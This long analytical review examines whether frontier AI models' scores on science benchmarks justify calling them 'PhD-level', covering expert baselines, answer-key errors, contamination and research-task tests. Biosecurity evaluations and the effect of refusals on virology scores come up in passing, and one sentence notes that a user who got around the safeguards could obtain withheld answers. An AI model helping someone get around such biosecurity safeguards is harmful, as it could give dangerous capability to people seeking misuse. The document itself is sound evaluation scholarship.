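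Time and tools are the conditions most likely to differ between studies. Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that in an earlier round of the Institute's tests, with more than 600 questions, the experts had web search and up to an hour. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts. The virologists had at most half an hour. The Institute's staff also tune the prompts and tools for each model on practice questions before the real test. People don't get this help, and a fair comparison would give the experts some practice as well.

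None of this helps a reader if the tester doesn't report it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how many people were in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why. OpenAI's 2024 announcement, which predates the standard, would have met very few of these recommendations. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three leading developers against the standard and found that many of the recommended details were included inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

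### Do the large margins survive?

For some of the results, a defender of the "PhD-level" label could accept all these complaints and still reasonably reply that the models are now too far ahead for a few points either way to matter. That reply is weak for other results.

It still doesn't establish the original claim. On Diamond, o1 scored about 7.5 points higher than OpenAI's recruits. If each score has the usual sampling error for 198 questions and the two are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is nearly nine points. The margin of error is probably somewhat smaller than that because the model and the people answered the same questions, but the calculation also leaves out the uncertainty from having an unknown number of recruits. OpenAI's evidence in September 2024 was therefore consistent with o1 being about level with its experts as well as with o1 being ahead.

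By September 2026 the reply is much stronger. GPT-6 Astra's 96% on Diamond is almost 15 points above the experts' 81%, which selection had already inflated. Plausible changes in pay, time or numbers would probably not close a gap that large for specialists working alone.

Specialists working together could score higher than one working alone. If three people who each get 70% of questions right vote on every answer, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time, which is o1's score. Five people would reach 84%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a hard question tends to be hard for everyone, but a real group can also do better than a vote if the one person who knows the answer explains it to the others.

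Voting helps much less when a model repeats its mistakes. Most accounts give o1's score as 78%, which comes from taking the majority answer across 64 attempts at each question. Its single attempts averaged 77.3%. GPT-4o gained more from voting, rising from 51% to 56%. Still, GPT-6 Astra's 96% is well above what a panel of five would score by voting.

The same arithmetic removes most of o3's lead on the Virology Capabilities Test. If three virologists each judged 74% of statements correctly and voted on each statement, they would get about 40% of the questions completely right. Five would get about 54%, ten percentage points more than o3. These panels are hypothetical, but o3 seems to have been roughly as good as a small group of virologists with half an hour per question, which is still remarkable for a model from April 2025.

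The 23-point lead in the UK Institute's biology set is far larger than the sampling error on 280 questions. It is less clear whether the lead would survive a baseline made up only of laboratory biologists, because nobody outside the Institute knows how much the policy specialists lowered the average. They would have had to lower it by 23 points to account for the whole lead. The small leads of early 2024, when models had only just reached the expert score, are much less secure.

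More recent results are consistent with GPT-6 Astra's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit whose staff helped to write the virology test, assessed a pre-release model that beat all the expert scores on its fixed question sets. But the comparison with experts becomes less informative as the lead grows, because a model that already outscores them can improve greatly and the comparison will still show only that it outscores them.

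Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, use a different yardstick for this reason. They use item response theory, a method from the design of school and professional exams. It estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so it can compare two models without any human scores. They found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. The method can rank models well above the human range, but it doesn't show how a given rank compares with human ability.

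### Which expert does the score describe?

The expert baselines measure what specialists can answer alone in about half an hour, so they understate what a working specialist can do. When a virologist's experiment fails, she normally checks her notes, asks a colleague who has had the same trouble, and perhaps repeats part of the experiment the next day before settling on an answer.

The experts' scores can still be useful, since the right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen suggest that experts with ample time and web access could represent the upper limit of human ability, while novices with little time could represent an ordinary user without AI. They found it helpful to decide beforehand, with the people who would act on the results, which baseline a model would have to beat to cause concern.

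A fair test of whether a model could replace a scientist would compare it with a scientist who has a free week and can consult her colleagues and notes. No question set has a baseline like that. For misuse, the relevant comparison is with the help an untrained person could otherwise get. Few virologists would give a stranger even half an hour of advice on a dangerous experiment, so a lone specialist with 15 to 30 minutes per question is, if anything, a demanding standard.

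The most obvious missing group is experts who use AI. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, but those experts had to work without LLMs. That rule makes sense for measuring what people know unaided, but it is getting further from ordinary scientific work. According to OpenAI, researchers already use its models to search the literature and work through proofs. Testing specialists with the same LLMs would show how much their training still adds. If they scored no higher than the novices, that would be much stronger evidence for the "PhD-level" claim, at least for answering questions, than any of the novices' leads over experts working without AI.

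## What besides expertise can change a score?

A model can gain or lose points on a question set for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. Some official answers are wrong, some questions have leaked into training data, and the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. Testers' choices also affect scores, such as how long the model may reason and whether it can search the web. Some of these factors raise scores and others lower them, and a few affect human experts just as much as models.

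### Wrong answers in GPQA's key

Diamond's selection rule should have removed most of the questions with a wrong official answer, but a specialist reviewer can agree with the writer for a bad reason. The GPQA paper acknowledges this and gives a range of 74% to 100% for the share of sound questions in Diamond.

Later checks suggest that the true share is near the top of that range. New experts reviewed Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of worked solutions with deliberate errors. Based on their disagreements with the question writers, the project marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original reviewers had already expressed doubt.

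*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical check that needs no experts. It looks for questions on which weak models answer almost at random while strong models agree on an option other than the official answer. Six of the 165 Diamond questions analysed fit that pattern. The pattern could mean that the official answer is wrong, or that a well-designed wrong option misled all the strong models. The paper leans towards the second explanation.

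The error rate matters most when scores are close to 100%. Suppose the answer key were wrong on 8% of Diamond's questions, or 16 of 198. Someone who answered every question correctly would match the key on only 182 and score 91.9%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96%, or 190 questions, so it would have to have matched the key's wrong answer on at least eight of the 16.

Luck is a poor explanation for those eight. A model that guessed blindly on the 16 questions would match the key on four of them on average, and on eight or more only about one time in 37. A model that had just answered 182 hard questions perfectly is also unlikely to start guessing on these. It's more likely that the model had memorised the key, picked up the same misconception as the question writer, or worked out what the writer meant to ask, none of which is the expertise the test is supposed to measure.

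The scores are much less puzzling with seven wrong keys instead of 16. The highest score possible from knowledge alone would then be 191 out of 198, or 96.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored one question below that. The top three models in Vals AI's final ranking, which come from three different companies, scored between 94.7% and 95.5%. Models that can answer nearly every sound question and disagree with the key on the bad ones should get scores like these.

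### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has a much bigger problem with its answers. In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of those tools and help from outside specialists. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully.

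The exam's filter made this worse, because a question with a wrong key would stump even a model that answered it correctly. If 4% of the 70,000 or so attempts had a wrong key, that would be 2,800 questions, and nearly all of them would be among the 13,000 that got past the models:

2,800 / 13,000 ≈ 21.5%

So the filter could raise a modest error rate about fivefold. This is only an illustration, since nobody recorded the error rate among the attempts and the human reviewers must have caught some mistakes afterwards.

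The organisers responded with their own check, which estimated expert disagreement at about 18% on a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. Under a rule closer to FutureHouse's, the figure rose to 25%, so part of the dispute is about how many experts must object before a question counts as bad. If 18% of the whole exam's answer keys were wrong, a perfect solver would score 82%, and the best model's 65% would be 17 points below the highest achievable score instead of 35. But the complaints were about biology and chemistry, which make up less than a fifth of the exam.

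In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Only 668 passed without changes. The team corrected another 1,143 and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. Many of the corrections changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores.

Still, the effect on scores was large. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, GPT-5.2 from 33.4% to 43.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. On the questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. The models also looked less overconfident. The typical gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy on those questions fell from 63 points to 28. Some of the confident errors on the original exam were therefore probably correct answers marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

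These gains may be somewhat too large. The team used answers from several leading models to help find suspicious questions, and this method is more likely to catch a wrong answer key when the models agree on a better answer. It could easily miss a wrong key that matches the models' own mistake. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The corrections did not change the order of the seven models in the results table, except to break one tie.

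### Leaked questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises scores. It can happen without intent to cheat, because developers train on vast amounts of web text and popular questions get copied around the web. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower version of the same problem. When many developers try to improve on one benchmark, they keep the techniques that happen to suit it, and scores rise faster than the underlying ability.

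To check for leaks, testers can plant a unique code in the file of questions and later see whether a model can reproduce it. They can also search for the questions online. The toolkit in *BenchMarker* (2026) does this, and it found 47% of the sampled questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A match shows that a model could have read the question, but not that it did or that it remembers it.

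A better test is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall. When researchers tried this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, models did significantly worse. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination. The private questions held back from Humanity's Last Exam allow a similar check.

The public evidence about leaks from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam is mostly indirect. Claude 4 Sonnet's low score on Humanity's Last Exam suggests that publishing the exam doesn't automatically give every later model the answers, but the score is very weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

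How much leakage would it take to produce the lead on Diamond? Suppose a model really was no better than the specialists, who scored 81.3%, but had memorised a share *c* of the answers, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score would be *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.813. To reach 96%, it would need

*c* = (0.960 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) ≈ 0.79

The model would need to have memorized nearly four-fifths of the answer key. That's a lot, but it's possible with 198 questions that have been available since 2023, so the calculation can't settle whether memorization explains the score.

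Unpublished questions are better evidence than published ones, which models may have seen in training. Models still outscored the experts on the UK AI Security Institute's unpublished question sets, by 23 points in biology. The models may have read papers that discuss the same facts, but so had the experts, and remembering the literature is a normal part of expertise.

*BenchMarker* also reports that removing the questions with signs of contamination didn't change how the models ranked. This is useful to someone choosing between two models, but it doesn't show that the benchmark compares models fairly with people. If every model has read the same web pages, a leak could raise all their scores without changing their ranking or helping the human experts.

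### Answering from the options

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. On questions it had not trained on, it got 39% right on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. An AI model had written many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which apparently made them easier to tell from the right ones.

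GPQA included explicit precautions against this kind of shortcut. SuperGPQA, a larger set that other researchers built with help from language models, was more vulnerable to it. A model that saw only the answer options got 34% right, compared with 10% for guessing. These results show that the options contain clues, but a model that can also see the question may not use them.

The options can also alert a model to a wrong answer. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually tried to solve a problem directly, then compared their answer with the options. If it wasn't there, they tried again or went through the options one at a time. Researchers don't have a list of possible answers to check their calculations against.

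The team measured how much the answer options help by removing them. Two people checked which Diamond questions had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without the options, and they agreed on 126. The models then wrote their own answers, and another model compared each with the official one. This automatic marking agreed with human markers about as well as the human markers agreed with each other. Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested got 60%.

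Blind guessing explains only part of the fall. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 70%:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

The rest presumably comes from ruling out bad options and second attempts. The models in this experiment date from mid-2025 or earlier, and many were small, so the 60% is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would score.

The Virology Capabilities Test is less exposed to this problem because a solver has to judge every statement as true or false. Chandak and colleagues tried a similar format on mathematics problems. It gave a score of about 50%, close to the 52% from free answers, while ordinary multiple choice gave a much higher one. (The two methods often disagreed on individual questions, so the match in the totals is partly luck.)

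### Effort, search and refusals

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and practice that testers use to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation lowers a score, sometimes by a lot, and probably explains most of the gap between GPT-5.1's two scores on Diamond.

Accuracy rises with the length of a model's reasoning only up to a point. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* groups models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam by length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then began to fall. The organisers conclude that letting models use more tokens isn't always better. But models probably write the most on the questions they find hardest, which alone could explain the fall.

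Testers can also make a model look better than it is by running it in several settings and reporting the best result. If repeated runs vary by about one percentage point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. That could change which of two nearly tied models ranks higher, but it would hardly affect a 15-point lead over the experts.

Search access usually raises scores. The increase is fair if the model finds a relevant paper, as a scientist would, but not if it finds the exam question with its answer, which wouldn't help it solve a new problem. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to write questions that a simple web search wouldn't answer, but the organisers then put 2,500 of those questions online. Testers who allow search therefore need to block pages that contain the questions.

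When testers count refusals as wrong answers, a model's score partly reflects its safeguards. This matters most in biology, where developers train models to decline some dangerous requests. If a model refused 5% of the questions on the virology test, its score could fall by up to five percentage points, depending on how many of those questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. The score would then understate the risk of misuse, because a user who got around the safeguards could get the answers the model had withheld.

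### How common are these problems?

Bean and colleagues reviewed the wider field, starting with 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences. Twenty-nine specialists read the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. Only 53% of these papers gave any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity, and 16% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared the models with people, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

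The percentages are somewhat rough, because two specialists who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which were published elsewhere. GPQA does fairly well by the review's standards, with specially written questions, several rounds of checking and a human comparison.

GPQA does less well on the reviewers' advice to measure abilities separately, since a single mark doesn't show whether a model lacked knowledge or reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest testing background knowledge directly and adjusting the score for it. On GPQA, that could mean asking a model to state the relevant physics principle before giving it the problem. Without such an adjustment, a rising score is weak evidence that models reason better, because they may just know more.

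### Could these errors overturn the models' lead?

Wrong answer keys can't create a lead on their own. A knowledgeable model and a knowledgeable person lose the same marks to them, unless one has some other reason to agree with the key. If 8% of keys were wrong and neither side matched them, a true lead of 15 points would appear as 13.8. Even the 18% from Humanity's Last Exam would shrink it only to 12.3. Weak elicitation and refusals also make models look worse than they are, so correcting for them would widen the lead.

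Leaked questions and multiple-choice options could account for the model's lead over specialists on GPQA. The questions are public, so the model may have trained on them. Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options only for models, so it's unclear how many points specialists would lose without them. A chemist who works out the answer from the question may hardly need the options. If she lost only a few points and the model lost 20, the model would no longer lead on GPQA Diamond.

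That argument doesn't carry over to the other sets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a standard check from the social sciences, that several tests of the same ability should give results that agree. Models beat specialists on GPQA, the virology test and the UK Institute's private questions, and these tests don't share the same weaknesses. The Institute's questions are open-ended and unpublished, so multiple-choice options or a leaked answer key can't explain the 23-point lead in biology. A sceptic would have to argue that the choice of experts or the marking guidance was badly flawed.

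We can therefore be fairly confident that the best models outscore individual specialists on written science questions. The size of their lead is much less certain, especially on GPQA, where removing the multiple-choice options lowered scores by more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the experts.

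## Do systems that beat experts on questions also do research at expert level?

If scores on science questions predict research ability, systems that outscore specialists on those questions should also do well on tasks taken from research. In 2026, several companies built tests that allow a rough check of this. One is *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 expert-written tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs. Liu, Ho and colleagues, who introduced it, say that the vast majority of biology benchmarks miss the complexity of research because their questions are usually narrow and test only knowledge.

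The best systems have done much worse on the new tests than on the old ones. This is weaker evidence that they fall short of human experts than it seems, because hardly anyone has measured how well experts would do on the same tasks.

### Analysing untidy data

In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) describe a test they built at OpenAI, with 129 problems in genetics and medicine. It tests AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps unsupervised. Each problem includes untidy data files, a short description of the study and a quantity to estimate. The agent has to work out what is wrong with the data, choose a statistical method and submit a number.

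In one problem, people are tested for a gene that causes disease in a child only if both parents carry it. The agent has to estimate how likely someone who tests negative is to be a carrier, and then the risk for a couple. Some signals in the data look like the harmful gene but are not. The test also misses a larger share of carriers with African ancestry, so using the average detection rate gives the wrong answer for them. The question covers every potential partner on a list, though only some of them took the test. An agent that handles only two of these three difficulties fails the problem.

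With real data, competent analysts often make different but equally defensible choices, so a test that accepts only one answer may be grading analysts' preferences. Li and Ho avoided this by simulating the data. They know the right answer to each problem, and they checked that reasonable variations in method still lead to it while plausible mistakes don't. Eleven outside specialists helped review 82 of the problems. Reviewers found some serious faults, including an official answer that came from a wrongly programmed method. OpenAI corrected these, but the other 47 problems had no outside review, so a few of the agents' failures may be due to errors in the answer key.

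OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best results in June 2026, solving 28.7% of the problems on average, or 31.5% in its Pro mode. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 3.1%, though its predecessor had scored about 93% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows four OpenAI models, each at its best reasoning-effort setting.

| Model | Average pass rate | Problems it never solved | Problems it solved at least half the time |
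|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 77.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 67.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 64.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 45.7% | 30.2% |

A typical problem has six points at which a plausible wrong choice leads to a wrong answer. If a model had the same probability *q* of making each choice correctly, and the choices were independent, it would pass *q*⁶ of the time. GPT-5.2's pass rate corresponds to a *q* of about 60% and Sol's to about 81%. Increasing *q* by a third would therefore raise the pass rate nearly sixfold. By the same formula, an expert who was right 90% of the time at each step would pass only 53% of the problems.

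This is a simplification, as the table shows. If Sol had a 28.7% chance on every attempt at every problem, it would fail ten attempts in a row on only about 3% of the problems. It actually failed every attempt on 46% of them. Most of its failures therefore come from problems it gets wrong every time, where running it again doesn't help.

OpenAI built GeneBench-Pro and also got the top score on it, which would normally be a reason for suspicion. But *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company used its own models to find problems that were too easy and make them harder, which should, if anything, have lowered its models' scores. In June, OpenAI forecast that models might saturate the test by the end of the year.

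The only comparison with people is an estimate of how long the problems would take an expert. OpenAI's reviewers thought a typical problem would take 20 to 40 hours, while Li and Ho estimated 10 to 40. One of the reviewers, the geneticist Alexander Strudwick Young, said that a graduate student would have found his problems challenging without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor. So a PhD student working alone might not do much better than Sol. Sol's score of 31% is disappointing given its near-perfect exam results, but without a score from experts, it can't show that Sol is below PhD level.

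### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho read the agents' accounts of their own work and repeatedly found the same failure. An agent would notice something odd in the data, deal with it only where it appeared, and carry on with an analysis that the oddity should have changed.

For example, one problem asks for the effect of a gene on the amount of a protein, which the simulated laboratory measured through six fragments of the protein. Two of the fragments respond differently from the other four. GPT-5.5 and Sol both removed the same faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while Sol saw that two disagreed with the rest and left them out. The stronger models weren't much better at spotting clues, but they were better at changing their method in response.

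Li and Ho compare the failure to findings from studies of human problem-solving, where novices make sensible observations but struggle to fit them into the wider problem. Unlike most novices, the models know enough to do well in exams, so this weakness doesn't show up in their exam scores.

Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, found something similar in newer models. Its paper *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. (LAB-Bench, with a hyphen, is an older set of biology questions.) The agent sees the records that existed at the time of the decision and has to commit to the next step. Each answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

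GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%. The five agents tested did best at interpreting past experiments, passing 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something was. They passed only 21% of the criteria that required them to choose, commit to or rank something. The best agent passed 9% of the 70 criteria about experiment design, and no agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

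In one task, a drug candidate that killed cells also set off a strong early signal inside them. Nobody knew whether the signal caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second.

The company tested whether its tasks were unreasonable by adding a one-sentence hint to each of five decisions that every agent had got wrong. The hint in the drug task was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five decisions right, and it met 15 of the drug task's 20 criteria, up from four. Luck alone would probably have produced some improvement, since the company had picked decisions that the model had just got wrong. But if the model had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a second attempt without a hint, it would get all five right only about once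 in 3,000 tries.

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and only need their attention redirected. They seem right, but they understate how much the hint contributes. Someone who already knew the answer wrote the hint, and picking out the evidence that matters is a large part of what a senior scientist does for a junior one.

LabBench also has weaknesses. Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model found trivial, which lowers the scores for the same reason as on Humanity's Last Exam. The marking also treats one laboratory's decision as correct, though another good laboratory might have decided differently. Biologists checked the tasks, but there's no score for biologists who attempted them without seeing the answers. A score of 41% is fairly good if two experienced scientists would match only 60% of each other's criteria, but poor if they would match 90%. Gamow Labs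 also has a commercial reason to draw attention to the gap, because it offers to make more such tasks for AI developers.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a more basic test, BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data. Laboratory workers constantly deal with failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A test built from published figures may miss this part of the work, because scientists choose figures that show a result clearly. OpenAI describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the test, and areas where models still fall short. Failing these everyday tasks would count against the "PhD-level" label more than failing a 40-hour analysis.

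### Reliable and occasional success

BioMysteryBench is the only one of these tests with a substantial human comparison. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions that each ask for a hidden fact about a real dataset, such as which organ some cells came from or which gene scientists switched off. The answers come from the original records or a separate laboratory test, so grading doesn't require agreement on the right method of analysis, and the questions can be too hard for people to solve.

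Up to five specialists tried each question. At least one specialist solved each of 76 questions, and none solved the other 23. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Claude Mythos Preview got 82.6% right on the questions specialists had solved and 29.6% on the ones they hadn't. Anthropic says its current models perform on a par with human experts and outperform panels of five on some questions.

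The second claim is true, but it could be true of almost any model. By definition, the panel scored zero on the 23 questions and 100% on the other 76, so a single correct answer on the 23 is enough to beat it there. Over all 99 questions, the panel solved 77% and Mythos Preview averaged about 70%. That comparison is unfair to the model, because the panel gets credit if any member is right.

A fair comparison needs the average score of one expert, and the sorting of the questions leaves that wide open. If five experts tried every question and all the questions were equally hard, each expert would have needed to solve only about 25% of them for the panel to solve 77%:

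1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.76

If instead every expert solved the same 76 questions, the average would be 77%. Anthropic's description of the panel is compatible with either case, so Mythos Preview may have scored nearly three times as high as a typical expert or slightly lower than one.

Anthropic ran each model five times on every question, and then asked Mythos Preview to analyse the results. Of the questions in the first group that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. Of those it solved in the harder group, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. These percentages imply that Opus solved nine of the 23 hard questions at all, four of them reliably and four occasionally, so the exact figures don't mean much. But Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, and Anthropic reports it for every model.

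A model that solves a question once in five attempts gets a fifth of the credit on a benchmark, but it may be worth much less than that in research, where the scientist has five different answers and no answer key. Opus 4.6 partly addressed this problem when it was unsure by often trying several methods and choosing the answer on which they agreed. Anthropic suggests that human scientists could learn from this strategy.

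Anthropic also found that Opus solved some hard questions through sheer breadth of knowledge. It recognised patterns that a human expert would have had to look up in a database or piece together from many papers. This is some evidence that the knowledge which question sets measure does help with research tasks. (In one case, the model's prior knowledge led it to the wrong answer.)

Refusals can lower the scores here as well. Vals AI runs BioMysteryBench independently and counts a task as failed if a model's biology filter blocks it.

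### Predicting results and inventing methods

OpenAI describes how it tried to test two more creative parts of research in the system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document released with the model. It calls both tests exploratory. Turner (2026) quotes the descriptions in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*.

In the first, Bio-Probe, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they ran in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. This largely avoids the problem of leaked questions, since there was no paper for the model to read. The task also resembles deciding whether an idea deserves a month of work, which scientists do constantly. But 21 results are very few. If each gave one yes-or-no prediction and half the hypotheses were true, a model would have to get 16 right before we could be confident that it was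 doing better than guessing.

In EUREKA-Bench, the second test, a model must develop a new computational method for making biological predictions, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on results that the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately. Both scores are necessary because a model could do well on accuracy by copying a good method, or on novelty by inventing a useless one.

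OpenAI also invited two pandemic scientists to see whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with new ideas in their field. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in a creative or novel way. This is two people's opinion about one sensitive subject, and they deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts. Still, it fits the LabBench results, in which models were much better at handling existing evidence than at choosing what to do next.

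### When AI systems attempt whole research projects

In all of these tests, the model still works on a problem that someone else has prepared. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing real research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

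Two papers are a small sample, and most human submissions are rejected too. NeurIPS turns down roughly three-quarters of its submissions, so a typical human researcher who submitted two papers would have both rejected about 56% of the time. The original authors knew the subject better than any other reviewer could, but they may have been harder to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The division between engineering and judgement is more informative than the verdicts because it matches what Li and Ho found in genetics.

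Claims of AI discoveries in biology have been harder to assess. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company credited AI agents at its biology laboratory with finding an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, gave biologists their best-known tool for editing genes, so a similar system could be important.

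The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports a different account from a group in Copenhagen, which says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the discovery has a contamination problem similar to that of a leaked exam. The model may have contributed a real insight, but nobody can measure how much it contributed without knowing what information it had and when. Dated records of everything the agents were given and each step they took would do much to settle the matter. Until there is an independent account of this kind, the episode is poor evidence for or against research ability.

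### Why mathematics looks different

The strongest case that AI does expert-level research comes from mathematics. In July 2025, the best AI score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. But these problems have known answers, so the results show great skill at set problems more than at research.

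OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes work that is closer to research. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Neither would be a full solution. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Altman's statement that OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem presumably refers to this claim.

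Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the formal statement of a theorem matches the intended claim and the proof passes, an error is very unlikely. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof can't establish that a result is new or worth knowing, so GPT-5's rediscovered proofs of 2025 would have passed the check too. Mathematicians have to judge novelty and value by reading the 722 papers, which will take time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it considers a solution.

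A new proof of an important conjecture would also need no separate expert baseline, because earlier mathematicians' failed attempts already provide one. Even a few such confirmed results would show that an AI system can do some research at or above the level of a professional mathematician.

It would be a mistake to assume that the same ability carries over to biology, because cheap checking makes occasional success far more valuable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. With a computer to pick out the correct one, 20 attempts will succeed almost 99% of the time:

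1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988

A biologist with 20 suggested experiments has no such checker. Reilly and colleagues point out that cells grow at their own pace, and that each experiment can take weeks and use up material. The model's suggestions therefore have to be right much more often to be worth following, even if robots do the physical work.

### One ability or two?

An optimist can point out that question scores and research scores have risen together. OpenAI's models improved on GPQA for three years and have improved on GeneBench-Pro with every major release. BioMysteryBench shows that broad knowledge can solve some research problems directly. Perhaps both kinds of test measure a single ability, and the research tests are just harder. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but under 5% on the original GeneBench. Since then, Diamond scores have had little room to rise, while scores on the genetics problems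 have climbed quickly. A growing child would show a similar pattern on a school spelling test and a university literature exam.

Scores that rise together over time are weak evidence of a link, though, because nearly everything about AI models improves with each release. Comparing models from the same date is more informative. In September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were only one or two questions apart on GPQA Diamond, but they scored 18.4% and 40.8% on LabBench. Their Diamond scores would have been almost no use in choosing between them for help with planning experiments.

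Part of the reason is that GPQA Diamond is saturated. It probably had some predictive validity when scores were spread between 40% and 80%, and a model that knew little genetics would surely have failed GeneBench-Pro too. But saturation doesn't explain why a one-sentence hint that added no biology could correct five wrong decisions. If the models had simply needed more of what GPQA measures, the hints should not have worked.

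The better reading of the biology results is therefore that this kind of research requires expert knowledge, but that judging evidence is a partly separate ability in which models have lagged. The gap may not last long, since Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro was more than double that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

GeneBench-Pro and LabBench can't show whether the models are still below PhD level on these tasks, because neither has an expert baseline. BioMysteryBench has a panel, but Anthropic's description of it doesn't give a typical member's score. Creating a baseline by having one expert attempt each of the 129 genetics problems would cost about $500,000 to $1 million, using OpenAI's own figures of 20 to 40 hours per problem and $200 an hour. That is expensive by the standards of academic research, but it seems reasonable for a company that has spent two years describing its models as PhD-level.

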